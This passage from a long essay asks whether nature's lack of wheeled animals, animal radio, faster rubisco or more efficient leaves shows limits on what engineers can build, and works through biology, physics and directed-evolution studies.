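| Cockroach | 65 | 0.004 |
| Rabbit | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Sikorsky helicopter | 3.5 | 0.07 |
| Cadillac | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Person walking | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Person in a wheelchair | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Salmon | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Person on a bicycle | 0.15 | 1.6 |

The cyclist does two to four times better than a Boeing 747 and falls within the albatross's range, without any help from the wind.

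Much of the spread in the table comes from size, because small animals use more energy per gram to move than large ones. A cockroach would use a lot per gram whatever kind of legs it had. A fairer comparison is between a person walking and a person on wheels. A bicycle cuts the energy used per gram by four fifths, but a wheelchair cuts it by only about a quarter, and the Cadillac uses slightly more per gram than the walker. Diamond gives two reasons why wheels save energy. Rolling meets less resistance than sliding, and a wheel turns at a steady speed, whereas a leg has to start and stop at every stride. A bicycle also supports the rider's weight on a saddle and lets the leg muscles work at a comfortable pace, so its wheels account for only part of the saving.

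Still, even a saving of a quarter is enormous by the standards of natural selection. If animals could have made that saving wherever they walked, we would need a good explanation for why they didn't.

### The joint and the missing half-wheel

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that wheels would serve animals well but that animals can't make them. On the annotation site Hypothesis (2025), a reader picks out a line, evidently from his essay "Kingdoms Without Wheels" (1981), saying that animals cannot build wheels "from the parts that nature provides". The difficulty is the joint, because any vessel that crossed from the body to a wheel would twist until it broke as the wheel kept turning in the same direction. Arteries and nerves can cross a knee because it swings through a limited angle and back. Muscles also couldn't spin a wheel directly, because they pull between two parts, so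 they would have to drive it through something like a pedal and crank.

This textbook explanation is weaker than it looks. Diamond objected that animals have many parts with no blood or nerve supply, such as claws, hair and scales. A wheel could be made of the same materials. Scholtz (2008), in *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel invention in nature and culture?*, describes how one might grow. The body would lay down a ring of horn or hardened secretion around a living core, the ring would come loose, and glands would supply a lubricant. Earthworms already do the first part, as a band of tissue around the worm secretes a ring of mucus that then comes loose from the tissue. Scholtz concedes that such a wheel would only roll passively, though the animal might push itself along with its tail.

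Some clams and snails have a rotating rod of protein and sugar in their stomachs, called the crystalline style. It grows continuously from a sac lined with cilia, tiny beating hairs that turn the rod. As it turns, it winds in strands of mucus, and it releases digestive enzymes as it dissolves. Biologists disagree about how fast the rod turns and whether it turns all the time, but it appears to rotate freely, and it needs no blood supply or muscle to drive it. The rod does not bear weight as an axle does, but it shows that an animal can grow a part that turns inside another part.

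Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature* (1993) also doubts Gould's explanation, but for a worse reason. The column argues that because electric motors pass current to a spinning rotor and some chemical reactors pass coolant through a rotating seal, whatever engineers can do must be possible in principle for nature. This is the argument from evolution in reverse, and it has the same gap, since engineers' ability to make a jet turbine doesn't show that evolution could produce one.

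A better explanation is that the intermediate stages are useless. The physicist Sean Carroll's 2007 post on the blog Preposterous Universe, *Designs, Intelligent and Stupid*, contrasts the wheel with the eye. A patch of light-sensitive cells is already useful, and each improvement makes it slightly more so, but half a wheel has no comparable use. Carroll adds that evolution explores small changes to genomes rather than to bodies, so a useful change to the body is available only if some small genetic change happens to produce it. The biologist Richard Dawkins made the same point about intermediate stages in terms of the fitness landscape, suggesting that legs may be a local optimum, separated from the wheel by "a deep valley" that no lineage can cross.

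The fitness valley probably lies between a very loose joint and one that rotates freely. A joint that swings through 90 degrees is useful, and one that swings through 180 degrees may be more so. But free rotation would cut off the part beyond the joint from the rest of the body, leaving the animal with a dead foot that slips. A wheel might evolve more easily from a part that was already dead and round, but that part would need some other use in the meantime. Nobody has shown that no such use exists. The claim that half a wheel is worthless rests on biologists' failure to think of one, which is decent evidence, though the same kind of reasoning was wrong about the eye.

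### Whether animals would want wheels

LaBarbera instead asked whether wheels would be worth having if an animal could evolve them. Diamond tested the idea by imagining a rat with retractable roller skates.

The rat's first difficulty is soft ground. A wheel presses a rut along its entire path, while a foot only dents the ground where it lands. According to Diamond, rolling resistance on medium to hard soil is five to eight times what it is on concrete, and on sand it is ten to fifteen times. A rough calculation shows how much of the wheel's advantage survives. Ignoring air resistance, the cost of rolling a kilogram through one metre is

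cost = C × g / efficiency

where C is the rolling resistance as a fraction of weight. Taking C as 0.01 for a tyre on concrete and muscle efficiency as 25%, the cost is about 0.4 joules. Walking costs 3.1 joules, so wheels win by a factor of eight. On sand, the rolling cost rises to between 4 and 6 joules. Walking gets harder too: Thierry Lejeune and colleagues found in 1998 that it takes 2.1 to 2.7 times as much energy on sand as on a hard surface, which makes it 6.5 to 8.5 joules. The wheel's lead shrinks from eightfold to somewhere between nothing and a factor of two. Small wheels suffer more than large ones, so a rat would probably lose even that.

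Soft ground alone might not be enough to rule wheels out, but obstacles are more serious. To pull a wheel of radius r and load W over a step of height h, a horizontal force at the axle has to reach

F = W × √(h(2r − h)) / (r − h)

If a step is a tenth of the wheel's radius, the force needed to get the wheel over it is about half the load. At half the radius, the force is 1.7 times the load, and it grows without limit as the step approaches the radius. *Science Musings*, in retelling LaBarbera's case, mentions that a six-inch kerb can stop a wheelchair. A wheelchair's main wheels are usually about 24 inches across, so that kerb is half their radius. A handbook of industrial robotics puts the practical limit at about 40% of a wheel's height. For a skate with wheels one centimetre across, that is four millimetres, so a twig thinner than a pencil would stop the rat.

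Larger wheels would help, but the smaller the animal, the more often it would meet something as high as its wheels. LaBarbera, drawing on work by the vehicle engineer Mieczysław Bekker, notes that small bumps are far more common in natural terrain than large ones. Diamond concludes that wheeled ants would be hopeless in most habitats. Wheels also turn badly in tight spaces, and the rat would have to keep its skates retracted most of the time in most places with plants. Animals can also use legs to climb, dig, jump and scratch.

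Swimming animals face none of these obstacles, but it is doubtful that a propeller would help them. Ship propellers turn about 60% of the power they receive into thrust, and aircraft propellers 80 to 90%. LaBarbera and Diamond put a flexible oscillating fin, such as a fish's tail, at 96 to 98%, and Diamond suggests that the puzzle is why engineers never adopted it. Those figures may be too high, since the best flapping foil that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested in a tank in the 1990s reached 87%. Even at 87%, a fish would gain little or nothing from a propeller.

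Diamond concludes that animals lack wheels because they are better off without them, not because they could not evolve them. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. Scholtz points out that some habitats are smooth and hard, and animals in several of them do roll. A mantis shrimp on the Pacific coast of Panama, *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, has legs too short to walk on land. When a wave strands it on a beach, it curls into a ring and somersaults backwards to the sea. A spider in the Namib desert pulls in its legs and rolls down dunes, and the caterpillar of the mother-of-pearl moth rolls away backwards when attacked. Dung beetles roll balls of dung several metres to a burrow, with the tips of their hind legs acting as an axle. Ball rolling has evolved independently several times, and several lineages have since lost it.

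So rolling evolves fairly readily where it is useful, which supports LaBarbera, but never with a wheel that turns against a body. The beetles roll a separate object, and the other animals roll themselves. If poor ground were the only obstacle, a true wheel would probably have evolved on some beach or salt flat by now. Most likely, wheels would have helped only the few lineages in suitable habitats, and those lineages had no path by which to evolve them. In the earlier calculation, q is therefore small, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about wheels from the absence of wheeled animals.

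### Camels and carts

People have sometimes done without wheeled transport too. Piore (2015), in *Professor’s Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*, reports the historian Richard Bulliet's finding that it disappeared from the Middle East between about 200 and 500 AD, as people switched to camels, and did not return to most of the region until after 1800. People there still understood the principle of the wheel and went on using potter's wheels and waterwheels.

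Gould cited this episode as evidence that a wheel's usefulness depends on its surroundings. In passages quoted on Hypothesis, he says that the Roman roads had begun to decay, camels did not depend on roads, and the craft of making harnesses and wagons had declined. In *Why They Lost The Wheel*, Bulliet (1973) rejects the part about roads. He argues that the roads fell into disrepair because the carts had gone, since people build roads for wheels. The dry ground of the Middle East suited carts better than the muddy forests of Europe did, and Turkish tribes drove wagons across the Central Asian steppe without roads.

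Bulliet's explanation is that camels cost less than wagons. A camel carried 300 to 500 pounds about 20 miles a day, ate desert plants that nobody else wanted, and needed little wood, which was scarce. The Roman emperor Diocletian's edict on prices set camel transport about 20% cheaper than wagon transport. Camels could not just pull the wagons, because the harnesses of the time worked badly even on horses. In Central Asia, where harnesses were better, wagons survived outside the deserts. Smithsonian Magazine does list the decline of roads among the possible reasons in Bulliet's 1975 book, *The Camel and the Wheel*, so Bulliet may have softened his view on roads.

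The episode is weaker evidence about animals than Gould suggested. The choice between an ox cart and a pack camel depends on fodder, timber and harnesses, none of which would matter to an animal with wheels of its own. But the episode does refute the assumption that wheels are so useful that anyone who could have them would, because a 20% difference in cost was enough to remove carts from a whole region for more than a thousand years.

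Human inventors were also slow to reach the wheel. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates it to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building sailing boats and harps. Thinking of a rolling cylinder was easy, but attaching a stationary platform to it was hard. Biologists see the same difficulty in joining a wheel to an animal's body. According to Bulliet, the oldest wheels, from Eastern Europe, formed one piece with their axle and turned with it, and wheels that rotated independently appeared about 300 years later.

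### Wheels inside cells

At the molecular scale, the argument's first premise is false, because organisms do have wheels. Many bacteria swim with a flagellum, a stiff corkscrew of protein with a rotary motor at its base. The flagellum rotates continuously and can reverse direction, though until the 1970s most biologists assumed that it waved to and fro. The motor of the gut bacterium *E. coli* turns about 100 times a second as the cell swims and up to about 300 times a second under light load. Researchers have measured 1,700 turns a second in the marine bacterium *Vibrio alginolyticus*.

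The other well-known example is ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. Protons flow through the enzyme and turn a central shaft, typically at a hundred or more revolutions a second, and each revolution produces three molecules of ATP. Human cells also contain enormous numbers of these rotating machines.

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky writes that evolution has invented the freely rotating wheel three times. In the comments he names these two and says he has forgotten the third. It may be the archaellum, the propeller that archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, use to swim. It works like a flagellum but seems to have evolved from a different structure, the hair-like filaments that many microbes use to grip surfaces.

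The joint that defeats a rat is no trouble for a bacterium, for several reasons. Gould's is diffusion. The time a molecule takes to drift a distance L is roughly

t ≈ L² / 2D

and D is about 10⁻⁹ square metres a second for a small molecule in water. Crossing a thousandth of a millimetre takes about half a millisecond. Crossing a centimetre, which is 10,000 times as far, takes 100 million times as long, or about 14 hours. Surface area also shrinks relative to volume as a part gets larger, so a large wheel has less surface through which to feed more tissue. A bacterium needs no blood vessels anywhere, let alone across a joint.

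The flagellum hardly needs feeding, because its filament is protein and not living tissue. It does need new protein to grow, and this passes through the joint, travelling up the hollow motor and filament to the tip, where it is added. Protons, or sodium ions in some species, drive the motor without a crank by flowing into the cell through a ring of proteins that push the rotor round.

Rotation is also more useful to a bacterium than to a fish. At a bacterium's size, water behaves like thick syrup, and a swimmer that flaps a stiff tail back and forth loses on the return stroke whatever it gained on the first. A rotating corkscrew avoids this problem because it has no return stroke. There are other solutions, such as the bending tail of a sperm cell, so the wheel was not inevitable even at this size.

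The half-wheel problem did not stop evolution either. The parts of the flagellum seem to have had other functions before they formed a motor. One proposal is that the flagellum evolved from a syringe that bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells, although genetic comparisons suggest that the syringe came later and that both descend from an older device for exporting proteins. Selection continued to improve the motor after it formed. All the flagellar motors discovered so far share a core structure, as Physics Today notes, and species in thicker fluids have evolved additional parts that give more torque. Asimov Press' *Animalcules and Their Motors* describes an extreme case in *Campylobacter jejuni*, a gut bacterium whose extra motor units sit further from the driveshaft, which increases leverage and gives a torque of about 3,600 piconewton-nanometres.

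Molecular wheels therefore count against the strongest form of the half-wheel explanation. A rotating machine can evolve when its parts are useful separately, and there were far more chances for this to happen in bacteria than in rats, because bacteria are so numerous and have gone through so many generations.

### Carroll's lesson for AI

In Preposterous Universe, Carroll also applies the lesson of the wheel to artificial intelligence. He accepts that the brain is a kind of computer, but says it is not the kind people know how to program. A designer divides a problem into tidy subprograms, but Carroll thinks evolution produced a machine whose functions are spread across the brain and interact at a distance. He thinks this is why reproducing the brain's behaviour had proved harder than many people expected. When he wrote, computers were much better than people at multiplication but still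 not very good at writing poetry.

Carroll argues that evolved designs are hard to copy because designers and evolution reach different kinds of solution, much as Kokotajlo later said about birds. Unlike LeConte, Carroll does not infer that machines cannot do what evolution did not do. The argument explains well why hand-written programs had failed to match the brain, but it has been a poor guide to which abilities would stay difficult. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found that ordinary readers could not reliably tell a language model's poems from those of famous poets, and on average rated the model's higher. Engineers were not limited to the kind of design that produced the wheel. The model's abilities came from a long series of small automatic adjustments to a network rather than from tidy hand-written subprograms, and this process is closer to Carroll's "organic design" than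 to the synthetic kind.

### Antennas made of flesh

Radio looks at least as useful as wheels. An animal could warn its relatives or find a mate through fog, foliage and darkness, over distances that no call can cover. The size of the antenna does not prevent it. A simple rod antenna works well when it is a quarter of a wavelength long, which is

L = c / 4f

for a frequency f and the speed of light c. At 100 MHz, in the FM broadcasting band, that is 75 centimetres. At 2.4 GHz, which Wi-Fi uses, it is about 3 centimetres, roughly the length of a shrew's tail.

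Flesh is a poor thing to make it from. Muscle conducts electricity by moving ions through salty water, and at these frequencies its conductivity is around 1 siemens per metre, against 60 million for copper. That makes it tens of millions of times worse. Consider a rod of muscle 75 centimetres long and 2 centimetres thick, at 100 MHz, where muscle's conductivity σ is about 0.7. With A for the rod's cross-section, its resistance to an antenna current is about

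½ × L / (σA) = ½ × 0.75 / (0.7 × 0.00031) ≈ 1,700 ohms

An ideal quarter-wave antenna has a radiation resistance of about 36 ohms, so the muscle rod would radiate about 2% of the power fed to it and turn the rest into heat. A copper rod of the same size would radiate more than 99%.

Two percent is low but not hopeless, and a thicker rod does better. In 2016 Mitsubishi Electric demonstrated television reception with an antenna made from a jet of seawater, which conducts only a few times better than muscle. Organisms can also make better conductors than flesh. Chitons, small armoured molluscs, cap their teeth with magnetite, an iron mineral that conducts thousands of times better than muscle, though thousands of times worse than copper. Poor materials would therefore make radio harder for an animal to evolve or use, but would not rule it out.

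### The speed of nerves

Speed is the harder limit. To transmit an FM radio signal at 100 MHz, an animal would have to drive current back and forth 100 million times a second. Animals produce electrical signals by opening and closing ion channels, which are protein gates in cell membranes, and a channel takes about a millisecond to respond. In that time, the FM signal completes 100,000 cycles and a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal completes 2.4 million.

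An animal could transmit at a frequency its cells can manage, but then the antenna is too short. At 1,000 cycles a second, a quarter of a wavelength is 75 kilometres. The power radiated by a much shorter antenna of length L carrying a peak current I is at most

P ≈ 40π² × I² × (L / λ)² watts

where λ is the wavelength. Suppose an animal a metre long could drive one ampere back and forth at that rate, which is about the most current that an electric eel delivers. It would radiate about four billionths of a watt. A Bluetooth headset radiates several hundred thousand times as much.

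Animals do send and receive light, another kind of electromagnetic wave, as when fireflies flash to each other. Light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, far faster than radio, but no cell has to drive it at that rate. A single molecule emits it when an electron drops to a lower energy level, and another molecule in the eye absorbs it. This method does not work for radio because radio photons have too little energy. A photon of green light has roughly 90 times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, so it stands out from the noise, whereas a photon at 100 MHz has about a 65,000th of that thermal energy and would be lost in the noise. Radio thus falls into a gap between the frequencies that ion channels can produce and those that molecules can easily absorb and emit.

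Radio would also be hard to evolve because transmitting and receiving are each useless without the other. This is true of any signal, but evolution usually avoids the problem because one half already exists for another purpose. Eyes, for example, helped animals find food long before any animal flashed signals at them. Natural radio waves, however, come mostly from lightning and space, and it is hard to see what an animal would gain by detecting either. This explanation is conjecture, though it fits what biologists know about the nearest thing to radio in nature.

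### Electric fish and robins

Some fish communicate through water with electric fields. African elephantfish and South American knifefish generate weak fields with an organ in the tail and sense them with receptors in the skin. They use the fields to find their way in muddy water and to recognise, court and threaten one another. Some knifefish signal continuously at close to 2,000 cycles a second, near the limit of how fast excitable cells can fire. When two glass knifefish with similar frequencies meet, each shifts its frequency away from the other's so that they stop jamming each other.

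Fish produce and detect electric signals without good conductors or fast switches. Their electric organs consist of modified muscle cells, or in one family modified nerve cells, stacked so that their voltages add up. Each cell produces about a tenth of a volt, and an electric eel has thousands of them stacked to reach several hundred volts. Electric organs have evolved at least six times. The ability to sense electric fields evolved first, because every living animal leaks a faint field into the water and a predator that can sense it finds hidden prey. When some fish began to produce stronger fields, others could already detect them.

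However, the field stays around the fish instead of travelling away as a wave, so this is not radio. The field's strength falls with the cube of the distance, so a fish has to produce a field eight times as strong to double its range. This limits most communication to a metre or so. The method also needs water to carry the current and would be close to useless in air, which hardly conducts.

The most surprising evidence about radio reception in animals comes from robins. European robins can find their migratory direction from the Earth's magnetic field, and in 2004 Thorsten Ritz and colleagues reported that weak fields oscillating at a few megahertz disoriented caged robins. Svenja Engels and colleagues confirmed a related effect in *Nature* in 2014, after years of experiments. Robins in ordinary wooden huts at the University of Oldenburg could not orient themselves. When the researchers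 screened the huts with earthed aluminium, which blocked electrical noise between about 50 kHz and 5 MHz, the birds recovered their sense of direction until the researchers added artificial noise inside the screens.

The leading explanation is that light striking a protein in the bird's eye creates pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons. The electrons' spins respond to the Earth's field, and radio waves at the right frequencies disturb them. Later experiments on blackcaps fit this account, since their compass was disrupted by noise at 75 to 85 MHz but not above 140 MHz. Theorists still have trouble explaining how such weak fields could have so large an effect.

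If the explanation is right, living tissue can respond at radio frequencies after all, through electron spins instead of ion channels. But radio waves only disrupt the robins' compass. There is no evidence that robins get any information from them, and a bird that is disoriented by a transmitter is still far from being able to receive radio signals, let alone send them.

Animals already have most of what a wheel would require. Clams rotate a rod of protein, joints produce their own lubricant, and horn is tough enough for a small rim. But animals lack a series of useful steps towards the wheel and enough flat, hard ground to make it worthwhile. *Science Musings* describes an imaginary, smoother planet on which wheels might have evolved. Smoother ground would not help animals evolve radio, which needs a better conductor than flesh and a current that changes direction 100,000 times faster than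 a nerve can manage. Heinrich Hertz achieved both in the 1880s with metal rods and a spark.

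## Enzymes, leaves and molecular machines

The argument should work better for the chemistry of cells than for wheels or radio. Natural selection has acted on some enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions, for more than three billion years, in microbe populations far larger than any animal population. Physics limits how fast some of these reactions can go, so biochemists can measure how close selection has come to that limit.

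### The diffusion limit

An enzyme can only convert molecules that reach it. In water they arrive by drifting at random, and in the 1910s the physicist Marian Smoluchowski worked out how often two kinds of drifting sphere collide:

k = 4πDRN

Here D measures how fast the two spheres drift relative to each other, R is the distance between their centres when they touch, and N is Avogadro's number. For an enzyme and a small molecule, D is about 10⁻⁹ square metres a second and R is about a nanometre, which gives 7.6 × 10⁹ per molar per second. If the solution held one mole of the small molecule per litre, each enzyme molecule would have 7.6 billion collisions a second. Most of these collisions miss the active site, the pocket where the reaction happens, so the practical limit is lower. BioNumbers' *Enzymes for Which kcat/Km Is Close to the Diffusion-Controlled Limit* puts it between 10⁸ and 10⁹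 per molar per second.

Biochemists describe an enzyme's speed with two numbers. The first, kcat, is the number of reactions each enzyme molecule carries out per second when it has as much raw material as it can use. The second, KM, is the concentration of raw material at which it works at half that speed. When raw material is scarce, each molecule's reaction rate is kcat/KM times the concentration. This ratio, the enzyme's efficiency, therefore cannot exceed the rate of useful collisions per unit of concentration.

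A few enzymes come close to the limit given by Smoluchowski's formula, and superoxide dismutase exceeds it, as Sandwalk's *Better Biochemistry* (2012) points out. The formula assumes that nothing pulls the target towards the enzyme, but superoxide dismutase's electric field draws its negatively charged target towards the active site.

Most enzymes are far less efficient than the diffusion limit allows. Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011), in *The moderately efficient enzyme*, collected measurements for several thousand enzymes and found that the average one carries out about 10 reactions a second. Its efficiency is about 10⁵ per molar per second, which is a thousand to ten thousand times below the limit.

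Bar-Even and colleagues offer two explanations. First, selection is weaker on some enzymes than on others. Those that make secondary products, such as pigments and toxins, are on average about 30 times slower than those in the cell's central chemistry. Second, small, greasy molecules give an enzyme little to hold. Enzymes bind much more tightly to molecules that carry a large handle, such as a phosphate group. The researchers think that further evolution, in nature or in the laboratory, could improve many enzymes.

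Selection for a faster enzyme can weaken quickly as the enzyme improves. If one enzyme accounts for 1% of the total delay in a chain of reactions, doubling its speed makes the whole chain about 0.5% faster, the next doubling adds 0.25%, and the eighth adds only 0.004%. If fitness rises in proportion, the eighth doubling is already below the human drift barrier of about 0.005%. Daniel Hartl, Daniel Dykhuizen and Antony Dean made a general version of this argument in 1985. It is weaker for bacteria because, with an effective population of 100 million, selection could still favour the nineteenth doubling. Chemical constraints or trade-offs elsewhere in the cell probably matter more there. Many enzymes also work where their substrate is plentiful, so a higher kcat/KM doesn't speed them up unless kcat itself rises.

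So the lack of a faster version of a typical enzyme is poor evidence that chemistry forbids one.

### Why RuBisCO is slow

Rubisco is the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar, the first step in how plants turn the gas into food. Weak demand cannot explain its flaws, because a better version would have been useful to nearly every plant that has ever lived. Tobacco's rubisco catalyses about 3.5 reactions a second, while the median for enzymes in central energy metabolism is about 79. Plants compensate by making so much rubisco that it accounts for 20 to 50% of the soluble protein in their leaves. In land plants, rubisco also reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide up to a quarter of the time, and the plant then spends energy and loses carbon processing the product.

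In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that rubisco is slow because it has to be selective. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small and nearly featureless, and rubisco has no binding site for either. It holds a sugar in a reactive form that either gas can attack. The enzyme can therefore favour carbon dioxide only during the reaction, by stabilising the halfway state that leads to the right product. The halfway states for the two gases differ most when they already resemble their products. But an enzyme that binds such a late state tightly also binds the product tightly, and takes longer to split and release it. By this argument, a more selective rubisco must be slower, and Tcherkez and colleagues suggested that all rubiscos might be nearly perfectly adapted to their surroundings.

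The evidence was a correlation across species, which has weakened in larger datasets. *Revisiting tradeoffs between rubisco kinetic parameters* (2019) still favours a chemical constraint, but on the grounds that rubisco varies so little. Its speed typically varies less than twofold and its selectivity by about 30%, whereas the speeds of most enzymes vary five- to tenfold.

Shared ancestry could produce both the correlation and the narrow range. If one ancestral plant had a slow, selective rubisco and another had a fast, unselective one, their descendants would show a tradeoff even if chemistry imposed none. Bouvier, Emms and colleagues (2021), in *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off*, corrected for this with a family tree of 137 flowering plants, and the link between speed and selectivity almost disappeared. The strongest remaining tradeoff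 was between speed and affinity for carbon dioxide, meaning how well the enzyme works when the gas is scarce, but one trait explained only 21 to 37% of the variation in the other. They conclude that the slow evolution of the rubisco gene has limited plants more than chemistry has.

If so, plant rubisco is partly a case of lag. Tcherkez and Farquhar disagreed later in 2021, arguing that the conditions in which plants photosynthesise explain the pattern better than ancestry does. But the rubiscos of red algae and their relatives don't fit the original tradeoff neatly. *Red Rubiscos and opportunities for engineering green plants* notes that they combine high selectivity with a smaller loss of speed.

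Until recently nearly all the measurements came from plants, so some obscure microbe might have had a much faster rubisco. *Rubisco is slow across the tree of life* (De Pins, Malbranke and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for one. The team chose some 500 of about 68,000 known sequences to cover the unexplored diversity, made them in *E. coli*, and managed to measure more than 250. None clearly exceeded 30 reactions a second at 30°C. The team then tested close relatives of the fastest ones and found nothing better. The record was 33 a second, from a reconstruction of an extinct ancestor.

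The fast rubiscos mostly come from microbes that live with little oxygen or that concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme. A tradeoff between speed and affinity predicts this, since an enzyme surrounded by carbon dioxide doesn't need to bind it tightly. Some rubiscos that seem to have evolved without oxygen are also slow, at 2 to 4 reactions a second. De Pins and colleagues suggest that the organisms carrying them never needed a fast enzyme. That may be true, but this explanation makes the tradeoff harder to test.

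In *A map of the rubisco biochemical landscape* (2025), Prywes, Phillips and colleagues made 8,760 of the 8,835 possible single amino-acid changes to a bacterial rubisco and put the variants into *E. coli* that could grow only if their rubisco worked. About 72% of the changes were harmful. Fewer than 0.14% seemed to help, all slightly, and the variants from this group that they purified were no faster, so the cells had probably just made more of the enzyme. A few changes improved affinity for carbon dioxide about threefold. In the two of these that they examined closely, speed fell roughly in proportion and selectivity stayed the same. This bacterial rubisco is therefore close to a local optimum for speed. Tcherkez and colleagues had proposed a trade-off between speed and selectivity, but this rubisco seems to trade speed for affinity instead.

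Of the cases so far, the argument is strongest for rubisco. The need is old and steady, the populations are enormous, and selection has tested the nearby variants many times. Anyone who wants a rubisco that runs at 100 reactions a second in ordinary air should take its absence from nature seriously.

### Attempts to improve it

Engineers have nonetheless made better rubiscos, at least by some measures. Their usual method is directed evolution, in which they mutate the gene, put the variants into bacteria that depend on rubisco, and keep whichever grow best. Improving one property often worsens another. Zhou and Whitney (2019), in *Directed Evolution of an Improved Rubisco*, obtained a bacterial enzyme that was 27% faster, but cells assembled 40% less of it, so a cell's total capacity would be about a quarter lower (1.27 × 0.6 ≈ 0.76).

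McDonald, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *In vivo directed evolution of an ultrafast Rubisco from a semianaerobic environment*, started with one of the fastest natural rubiscos, which runs at 25.8 reactions a second but works badly in air because oxygen interferes with it. After six rounds of evolution in normal air, their best mutation raised the enzyme's efficiency in air by 25%. In the almost oxygen-free conditions the enzyme came from, the mutants were about 16% worse. This is what Bostrom and colleagues call an altered tradeoff. The change would not have helped the bacterium in its natural habitat, so the fact that it hadn't evolved was not evidence against trying it.

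In *The fitness landscape of a form II rubisco in a photosynthetic bacterium*, Hoffmann, Knave and colleagues (2026) screened 15,000 variants of a related enzyme inside a microbe that produces its own oxygen. They characterised two of the best. Both reacted less efficiently with oxygen, and one was also faster.

Plant rubisco has been harder to work with, because until recently nobody could make it in bacteria. *Machine learning–assisted directed evolution of plant Rubisco* (McDonald, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a considerable improvement to the tobacco enzyme. The team used an AI model trained on protein structures to pick 49 promising positions, then tested about 400 variants at those sites. An earlier search by random mutation had screened about 500,000 variants and found fewer improved ones. The best change replaced a single amino acid, threonine, with isoleucine. It raised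 the enzyme's speed from 3.5 to 4.5 reactions a second and its efficiency in air by 43%, without changing its selectivity. The team's model of a leaf predicts that the improved enzymes would fix carbon 15 to 25% faster at today's carbon dioxide levels.

The improved enzyme is still ordinary by nature's standards, so that result is less of a defeat for natural selection than it sounds. Its efficiency in air is 168 per millimolar per second, and rubiscos from plants with the same type of photosynthesis range from 86 to 251. A variant combining the five most successful changes did slightly worse than the best single change, and variants with ten or twenty could not support growth.

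The evolutionary optimality challenge also applies especially strongly here. Changing a single letter in three of the four DNA codons for threonine produces a codon for isoleucine, so the mutation must have occurred in plants many times. If it made photosynthesis 15% faster, it should have spread. McDonald and colleagues suggest several drawbacks that might have prevented this in a real leaf: the plant might make less of the enzyme, the enzyme might produce more of a substance that blocks it, or it might be harder to switch on. They have shown that the altered enzyme assembles in leaf cells, but they have not yet grown plants that depend on it. The challenge is a reason to expect somewhat disappointing results when they do, although drawbacks that would stop the mutation spreading in the wild may not matter in a fertilised field.

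A plant breeder's goal is faster carbon fixation, and rubisco is only one way to achieve it. Some bacteria use other enzymes, the enoyl-CoA carboxylases/reductases. The best of these fix carbon dioxide roughly 20 times faster than plant rubisco and, unlike rubisco, do not also react with oxygen. In 2016 Thomas Schwander, Tobias Erb and colleagues built a carbon-fixing cycle around one of them, using 17 enzymes from nine organisms, and ran it in a test tube. Plants could not easily evolve such a cycle, because most of its parts are useless until the others are in place. So rubisco may be close to as good as it can get, while carbon fixation as a whole is stuck at a local optimum.

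### Leaves and solar panels

The same question arises for the whole leaf. In 2008 Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated the largest share of sunlight that a plant could turn into biomass. They made separate calculations for the two main types of photosynthesis, C3 and C4. Most plants, including wheat and rice, use C3. Maize and sugar cane use C4, which pumps carbon dioxide towards their rubisco. The table shows what happens to 100 units of sunlight in the leaf at 30°C and the carbon dioxide level of the time.

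| Energy left after losses to | C3 plants | C4 plants |
|---|---|---|
| Light of colours the leaf can't use | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Reflection and light passing through | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Surplus energy of bluer light, lost as heat | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Making sugar | 12.6 | 8.5 |
| Clearing up rubisco's mistakes with oxygen | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| The plant's own respiration | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Over a growing season, the best crops convert about 2.4% (C3) and 3.7% (C4) of the energy in sunlight into biomass, and most convert far less. Ordinary silicon solar panels convert 20 to 24% into electricity. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 34.85% with a small cell that stacks silicon under a second material, perovskite. On these figures, engineers have exceeded the leaf's theoretical maximum efficiency by a factor of four or more.

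The comparison overstates the panel's advantage, because a leaf produces stored chemical energy, while a panel produces electricity that someone has to use at once or store. Using the electricity to split water keeps about 70% of the energy as hydrogen, which reduces a 22% panel's efficiency to about 15%. Turning the hydrogen into biomass loses more energy. In 2016 Chong Liu, Daniel Nocera, Pamela Silver and colleagues fed hydrogen from split water to bacteria, and calculated that the system would convert about 10% of the energy in sunlight into biomass if it ran on an 18% solar panel. That is about twice the limit for a C3 plant, but the system used pure carbon dioxide, whereas a leaf has to extract it from air, which contains about 0.04%.

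A leaf also builds itself out of air, water and a few minerals. In bright light it replaces a key protein in its light-harvesting machinery about every half hour, because sunlight keeps destroying the protein. Solar panels come from factories, and nobody has made one that repairs or reproduces itself. Making a panel takes energy, but the panel generates that much in roughly a year and lasts for 25 years or more.

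Some of the leaf's waste also reflects competition between plants more than the limits of chemistry. In full sun, a typical C3 leaf at the top of a plant gets several times more light than it can use, because rubisco and the steps around it cannot keep up, and it gives off the surplus as heat. Absorbing more colours would gain it little, but catching light it cannot use keeps that light from competitors below. In 2017 Henning Kirst and colleagues grew dense stands of tobacco with smaller light-catching structures, and these plants produced about 25% more biomass than normal tobacco. A crop does better if every plant leaves some light for its neighbours, but a wild plant that did so would lose out to one that didn't.

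### Enzymes designed from scratch

Researchers improving rubisco start from a natural enzyme, but since about 2008 protein designers have also tried to make enzymes with no natural template. For most of that time, their designs were thousands of times less efficient than natural enzymes until researchers improved them by directed evolution. In 2025, several designs worked well without further improvement in the lab.

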